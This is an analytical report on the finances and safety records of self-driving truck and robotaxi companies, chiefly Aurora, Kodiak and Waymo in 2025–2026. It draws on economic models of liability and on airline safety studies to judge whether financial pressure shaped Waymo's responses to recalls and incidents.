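Aurora says the 200 trucks will bring in revenue at a rate of about $80 million a year, or $400,000 per truck. At $2 a mile, each truck would have to drive 200,000 miles a year, or almost 17,000 a month. Aurora's record for a single truck, set in 2025, is just under 18,000 miles in a month, so the average truck would have to nearly match that record every month. At the industry's average of about 9,000 miles a month, the fleet would bring in $43 million a year.

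Rain and other bad weather restricted Aurora's operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, according to its *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. Software released in January 2026 was supposed to let the trucks drive in rain and strong wind, and the new fleet's mileage will show how well it works. Demand seems to be a smaller problem than weather, since Aurora had already assigned all 200 trucks to customers by July.

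At the second-quarter rate of $225 million, Aurora's $1.2 billion would last 5.3 quarters, until about the end of October 2027. If Aurora continued at that rate until the middle of 2028, its target year for positive free cash flow, it would need $1.8 billion, about $600 million more than it had. Freight revenue alone will not cover the shortfall, because even $80 million a year is only $20 million a quarter before the cost of running the trucks.

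FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Aurora expected its revenue in 2027 to be 150% higher than in late 2026. If that comparison is with the $80 million rate, revenue in 2027 would be about $200 million. Aurora also hopes to break even on the trucks themselves, before research and overheads, by the end of 2026. A year earlier its finance chief, David Maday, had given early 2027 as a possible date for a gross profit, according to TribLive (2025), so this is one target Aurora has brought forward.

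Aurora will almost certainly sell more shares, and the price it gets depends partly on investors who bet against the stock. One of them, the investment firm Kerrisdale Capital, published a report arguing that Aurora "does not have a viable business model" and would dilute its shareholders for about a decade. The shares fell about 7%, according to Weiss Ratings' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. (AUR) Down 5.5%* (2026). In November the law firm Bleichmar Fonti & Auld cited a 13% drop in its *AUR Stock Drop Notice* (2026), which announced an investigation into possible securities fraud. Law firms often publish such notices to find clients after a share price falls, so the announcement is not evidence of wrongdoing.

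### Kodiak sells the driving

Kodiak, which former Uber engineer Don Burnette co-founded in 2018, went straight to driving trucks owned by customers, while Aurora is starting with trucks it owns. Kodiak's main driverless customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, buys the trucks and pays Kodiak to drive them. They carry sand for oil wells over private roads in West Texas, where there is little traffic and work goes on around the clock.

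Kodiak's trucks began driverless work there around the start of 2025, a few months before Aurora's first run. By the end of September, Atlas had ten of the trucks and had committed to 100, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. The trucks had by then completed more than 5,200 hours of paid driverless work, up 166% in three months. The fleet doubled from five to ten during that quarter, so each truck averaged between three and a half and seven hours of work a day. A human driver could work that long, so the advantage of running day and night was not yet visible in the figures.

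As in Pony.ai's joint deployments, the buyer supplies the capital and bears the loss if the trucks stand idle. Private roads also let Kodiak earn money from software that cannot yet handle a busy highway. But the number of sand mines is limited. At an illustrative fee of $150,000 per truck a year, all 100 of Atlas's trucks would bring Kodiak $15 million a year.

Kodiak therefore also needs to operate on highways, and planned to launch driverless long-haul service in the second half of 2026. It went public in September 2025 by merging with a shell company, at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. Unlike Embark in 2021, it already had a customer using driverless trucks when it listed.

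Aurora's planned switch from haulage to subscriptions leads to the same arrangement. Until then, Aurora holds the operating licence, controls the trucks and insures them. The first big test is Hirschbach Motor Lines' plan to add 500 Aurora trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028. The companies have signed a memorandum of understanding, which is weaker than an order.

### Whether freight will pay before taxis

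A self-driving truck can save more in drivers' pay than a robotaxi. A truck that drives 200,000 miles a year saves about $200,000, while a robotaxi that drives 60,000 miles at 15 miles per hour saves about $120,000 if a driver is paid $30 an hour. Freight also moves at night, when most taxis are idle, and hauliers are used to buying their own trucks.

A truck developer may therefore break even with a smaller fleet than a robotaxi company. If Aurora collects 85 cents a mile and spends 20 cents of it on remote assistance and support, a truck that drives 200,000 miles a year would contribute $130,000. About 6,900 such trucks would cover annual cash use of $900 million. At the industry's average mileage, Aurora would need about 12,800. By the earlier estimate, Waymo needs at least 39,000 more cars to break even, even if every one is as busy as those in California.

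These numbers also weaken Kerrisdale's argument that the market is "far too small". Americans operate roughly three million tractor-trailers, and 12,800 is less than half of one percent of them. Kerrisdale's argument about the share price is stronger, because investors who valued Aurora at nearly $10 billion in 2025 expected it to do much more than break even.

Driverless taxis have so far sold better than driverless trucks. Waymo probably takes in more than $100 million a quarter in fares, compared with Aurora's $2 million in revenue, and people pay more to ride in Waymo's cars than in an ordinary taxi. A haulier has no reason to pay extra for a truck without a driver, so Aurora has to be cheaper or faster than a driver who costs a dollar a mile. On short routes it may be neither.

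Aurora's target of 2028 for positive free cash flow looks too early. Roush, which fits Aurora's equipment to trucks, expected to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October 2026, which would produce about 2,250 by the end of 2028. The other trucks Aurora needs would have to come from Volvo and from the use of cheaper third-generation equipment, which the supplier Aumovio will not start making until the second half of 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora could reach positive free cash flow sooner by cutting research, but its trucks still have to learn to handle more roads and weather conditions.

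Freight probably needs less capital than taxis to reach steady cash flow, but it is unlikely to get there much sooner. Waymo is several years ahead in paid driverless service and has a parent company that can cover its losses. Aurora has to raise money from new shareholders about a year before it plans to stop needing it.

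## 2025 and 2026: Safety decisions under pressure to expand

Waymo is in much less danger of running out of money than Aurora. Yet between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes while the company expanded to new cities. Economic research on how a company's finances affect the care it takes helps in judging how much financial pressure influenced Waymo's decisions.

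### What a company stands to lose

An accident can do more harm than the company responsible can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company takes too little care, because damages above its assets cost it nothing. Let *x* be the spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *L* the harm it would do and *y* the company's assets. The public is best off when the first sum below is smallest, but the company minimises the second.

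Public: *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

Company: *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*

Suppose a $2 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%, and the company has $50 million.

| Average yearly loss | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the public | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Damages the company can pay | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

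The precaution is worth far more than it costs, but the company would spend $2 million to save itself $0.5 million. If it had to pay for every accident it caused, it would need $200 million in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, so the precaution removes the whole risk of liability instead of half, and the threshold falls to $100 million.

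Insurance for the full $500 million would help if the insurer could check that the company had taken the precaution, since a fair premium would then fall from $10 million to $5 million. But a company with $50 million has little reason to buy such a policy when being uninsured costs it an average of $1 million a year. Compulsory insurance can even reduce care if the insurer can't observe how careful the company is. An insurer can easily verify that a car has a particular sensor, but not how thoroughly engineers tested last week's software.

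Governments can also require minimum assets, make parent companies liable or regulate safety directly. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warned that asset and insurance requirements may keep out some companies that ought to operate. California requires self-driving companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, which is 1% of the harm in the example.

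An accident can cost a company more than damages. Cruise lost far more from its suspension than from its fines. If the accident in the example would also destroy a business worth $1 billion, the precaution saves the company 1% of $1.05 billion, or $10.5 million, which is more than five times what the precaution costs.

But a precaution that takes time can endanger the same business. If a three-month delay raises the chance of running out of money by two percentage points, it costs the company an expected $20 million, nearly twice what the precaution saves. A company that is short of cash may therefore pay for quick precautions and skip slow ones.

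Waymo, by contrast, has plenty of cash and far more to lose. If a terrible accident cost it a tenth of its $126 billion valuation, reducing the annual chance of such an accident by one percentage point would be worth $126 million a year. By this reasoning, Waymo should be among the most careful companies in the industry. But its valuation depends on future growth, so expanding more slowly threatens it too.

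### Evidence from airlines

Airlines offer decades of data on money and safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins. She used each airline's margin from the previous year because an accident itself reduces profit. She also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes, Alaskan weather and the improvement in safety over time.

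In Rose's study of airlines, an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with an average record in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The margin of error is wide, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

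| Airlines, by number of flights | Change in accidents with a margin 7.6 points higher |
|---|---|
| All | 7% fewer |
| Small | 16% to 21% fewer |
| Medium | 3% to 14% fewer |
| Large | No clear effect |

The accident data alone could not establish that the groups differed. Reports of less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986 showed a much clearer difference, although some airlines may report incidents better than others. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money or face closer inspection.

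A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 reached a different result. It found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, which announced the study. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. On this account, accidents are most likely when managers are close to a target and small savings could help them reach it.

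Rose's result gives more reason to worry about small developers than about Waymo. Madsen's fits a team close to a milestone, such as the Uber staff who were preparing a ride for their chief executive before the Tempe crash. Neither study is a close match for robotaxis, because airlines work under detailed federal safety rules and most make money in most years.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Waymo's cars are also designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025, most of the fleet received software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its stop arm was still out. This explanation and most of the 2025 dates below come from Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety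 Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | First case Waymo knows of |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders an urgent software fix |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix in all 3,067 affected cars |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| January 12, 2026 | Another case in Austin, which the NTSB is investigating |
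| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a review of whether the fix worked |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the first federal investigation. In the case that drew attention, a Waymo car came out of a side street, turned left around the front of a school bus near children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm.

Waymo kept its whole fleet running during the six weeks between the first case and the start of the repair. The filing doesn't discuss returning to the previous software, which would have kept the cars in service but undone the release's other changes.

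The Austin school district counted 19 illegal school bus passings by Waymo's cars and asked the company to stop driving when children were going to and from school. On November 24 the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By then the district had reported five more cases in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In one case a student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by GovTech. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reported that Waymo refused to stop and did not explain why.

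Lost fares don't explain the refusal. Suppose Waymo had 200 cars in Austin, each giving 20 rides a day at $16, and a four-hour daily break eliminated a fifth of those rides. Waymo would have lost $12,800 a day, or about $2.3 million over a 180-day school year. It may have worried more about the precedent, since other cities have school buses too. It also believed that the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers. If that was right, replacing them with human drivers at school times would have made children less safe.

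That belief now looks doubtful but not clearly wrong. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the cases NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. But those cases cover almost 12 months after the fix and only two months before it. If 40 of every 100 came before the fix and 60 after, the monthly number would have fallen by about three-quarters, even though the fleet was growing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Even if the number of cases fell that much, the cars kept doing something Waymo had said it had fixed.

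The fines were unlikely to matter, because Texas charges at most $1,250 for a first offence and 19 fines at that rate would total less than $24,000.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that some waited in the road and added to the congestion.

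Waymo itself had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when its fleet was small. The company kept carrying passengers for several hours, suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day. With an illustrative 1,000 cars in the area, a full day without rides would have cost about $480,000.

If 700 cars stop together and 70 assistants take 30 seconds to help each one, the last car waits five minutes. Doubling the number of assistants on duty would halve the wait and cost about $25 million a year at $40 an hour per assistant, which is small compared with the segment's losses. Waymo instead decided to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they would request help less often. This is cheaper and works for a fleet of any size, but it relies more on the cars' software to make the right decisions.

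### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these cases on April 20 and limited freeway driving until the company had better information about planned closures. The limits applied to Phoenix, according to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

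Freeway rides continued in the San Francisco Bay Area. On May 18, seven cars there drove between traffic cones into lanes where people were working. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that one passenger feared for their life and that Waymo offered three free rides.

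This time Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and kept the cars on city streets. It began installing new software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25. The Phoenix cases had already shown that the cars could miss a closure, which was a reason to pause everywhere in April. But those cars had missed signs at ramps, and an engineer could reasonably have thought that a list of planned closures would solve the problem.

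Waymo hasn't published how many rides it lost because of the pause. If the areas with freeway service provide four-fifths of its 500,000 weekly rides and lost a tenth of those rides, the pause would have cost $800,000 a week, or a little over $4 million in total. That is less than 0.5% of what Alphabet's Other Bets spend in the same time.

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn, eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That makes 11 cases in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The comparison is rough, because the fleet had grown by about a sixth and the two sets of cases may be defined differently, but the June repair had not solved the problem. Another car drove onto the shoulder to get around police who were slowing traffic.

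### California steps in

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. Three had driven into a closed section of US Route 101 on November 5, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The order covers Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

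Waymo then stopped using freeways in other states too, without being ordered to. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, listed five areas with freeway rides: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo continued service on city streets in all five.

In May, a fault led Waymo to take its cars off freeways within a day. By November 6 it had eight new cases of the same fault, and three days later its cars were still on freeways. Stopping in mid-October would have cost about $3 million in fares before the DMV acted, at the illustrative rate of $800,000 a week. Waiting has probably cost more, because Waymo now needs the DMV's consent to return in California. The company also depends on regulators' goodwill for its plan to run 20,000 vehicles.

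The DMV had suspended all of Cruise's driverless service in 2023, but it barred Waymo from only one type of road. A regulator can impose a partial ban sooner and on weaker evidence, since a mistaken one does less damage to the company and its passengers. Rules that California adopted in 2026 also set standards for remote staff and let officials order cars out of an emergency area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

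### Two recalls in one day

On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. One concerned the closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer but started moving when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished correcting that fault on November 6, so the cars kept running and the recall cost it almost nothing.

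A car maker that recalls 4,488 vehicles has to write to the owners and pay dealers for repairs. Waymo owns its cars and updates them over the air, so a recall is mostly a legal filing. Waymo had issued at least eight recalls by November, but the number is therefore a poor measure of danger or expense. How quickly the company restricts its cars is more informative.

| Problem | First case in the filings | First repair or restriction | Days between |
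|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | Starts installing a fix, with no pause | 44 |
| Construction zones, Phoenix | April 11, 2026 | Limits freeway driving | 9 or more |
| Flooded road | April 20, 2026 | Changes where and when cars drive | 0 |
| Construction zones, Bay Area | May 18, 2026 | Limits freeway driving | 1 |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | The DMV bars the cars | Up to 41 |

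NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo car encountering floodwater it could not cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo restricted its cars the same day.

Waymo acted fastest after a dramatic event or several events on the same day, and slowest when cases came one at a time. This weakness is common in organisations and can occur without a financial motive. Money may also have played a part, because the fastest restrictions affected freeways and flooded roads, which bring in little revenue, while the school-bus problem affected the city streets the business depends on. But freeway crashes are more likely to be fatal, so Waymo had a good safety reason to act faster there.

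The autumn delay is the hardest to defend, because stopping would have cost little and Waymo already knew about the danger. Its managers may have thought the cases were harmless because nobody was hurt. They were also far behind their target of a million weekly rides by the end of the year, and a second freeway pause would have made it public that the first repair had failed. No document published so far shows that the target influenced them.

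Shavell's mechanism explains very little of this, since Waymo can pay for almost any accident. The pressure on Waymo comes from what investors expect it to become. Waymo's higher number of recorded faults does not show that poorer companies are safer, because Waymo drives far more driverless miles in the United States than anyone else and publishes more about its crashes than Tesla does.

### Eighty-two percent fewer injury crashes

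Waymo's best defence is its crash record. Fortune reported in November that Waymo had found its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would injure about 208 people over that distance. An 82% reduction would leave 37, a difference too large to be due to chance.

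In published studies, Waymo's own researchers compare its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. They take the human rates from police records in the cities where Waymo operates, adjust them for the districts its cars drive in and add an allowance for unreported crashes. This allowance raises the human rate, which favours Waymo, but it is reasonable because Waymo has to report even minor crashes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, so the agreement between the two methods strengthens the case that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

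Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a company could make its record look better by driving more on freeways and comparing itself with people on city streets. This can have had only a small effect on Waymo's record, because the company drove most of its 270 million miles before it offered freeway rides or while they were a minor part of the service.

Empty cars are a bigger problem for the comparison. A human-driven car always has at least one person aboard who can be hurt, but 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider. Even if empty cars could never be in a crash with injuries, and all of Waymo's injury crashes had happened on the other 52.1% of its miles, its rate on those miles would still be 65% below the human one. The true correction is much smaller, because an empty car can injure people outside it.

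The human average also includes drunk, tired and teenage drivers. A passenger who would otherwise take a taxi is choosing between Waymo and a sober professional in a fairly new car, and that difference is probably smaller than 82%.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to a model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. This estimate is based on the human driver also approaching at 17 miles per hour, but a careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have slowed down earlier. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

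The crash record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo had driven only about that many. By late 2025 at least two people had already died in crashes involving its cars. In San Francisco a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and in Tempe a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo before another vehicle struck him. Waymo's cars do not seem to have caused either crash, but human death rates also include crashes the driver did not cause, so both deaths count. With two deaths, the method requires about 580 million miles.

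Even a perfect record over 580 million miles would cover a mix of old and new software. A software update introduced the school-bus fault to cars that had handled buses better before. None of the cases covered by that recall or the freeway recalls led to a collision, so the injury statistics don't include them.

### Whether delay costs lives

The argument for expanding quickly is that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths, as Kalra and Groves argued in a 2017 RAND study. Human drivers kill nearly 40,000 people a year in the United States, and Waymo's cars appear to be much safer, so the argument against banning them is strong.

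It is a much weaker argument against a pause. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly 15 million every four weeks. If it stopped its whole fleet for four weeks and people drove those miles instead, human drivers would injure about 12 people at the national rate, compared with two for Waymo. City streets are more dangerous than the average road, so the real difference would be larger. Ten or more extra injuries would be a serious harm, and a reason not to stop an entire fleet over a minor fault. But a freeway pause does far less harm, because Waymo can still carry most of its passengers on other roads.

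The large numbers in the RAND study depend on self-driving cars replacing a large share of human driving over decades. Waymo accounts for less than one ten-thousandth of the miles driven in the United States. A short pause affects the long-term total only if it slows the whole expansion, for example by exhausting a company's cash or its investors' patience. That could happen to a small developer, but Waymo can afford a short pause.

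A serious failure could also delay the technology for every company, as the stoppage in Wuhan did in China. An estimate of the lives lost to delay should include the delays that expanding too early can cause.

Critics of fast growth reply that a good record in familiar places doesn't prove the cars are safe in new ones. Waymo planned to launch in more than 20 cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo, where people drive on the left. American Bazaar linked this expansion to unusual situations that the cars handled badly. Waymo is also introducing a new vehicle with fewer sensors.

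An average can hide such problems. Suppose 90% of Waymo's miles are in familiar conditions, where its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 10% are in new conditions, where they are no safer than people. Waymo could accurately report 74% fewer injury crashes across its whole fleet even though residents of the new cities got no safety benefit.

Regulators can slow a company's growth without stopping it. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the California DMV approved a larger service area, including San Diego and Sacramento, on November 21, 2025, while the school-bus investigation was open. The California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan only in August 2026 (CPUC, 2026), and rides in San Diego began about three weeks later. The nine-month wait did not prevent the autumn's freeway problems, because they occurred on roads where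 Waymo was already allowed to drive.

The stronger case is for continuing the service but restricting any part with a known fault until independent checks confirm the repair. It would also help if companies published crash rates separately for each city and major software release. Passengers in Denver need to know how the cars drive in snow, which they can't learn from a record built mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.
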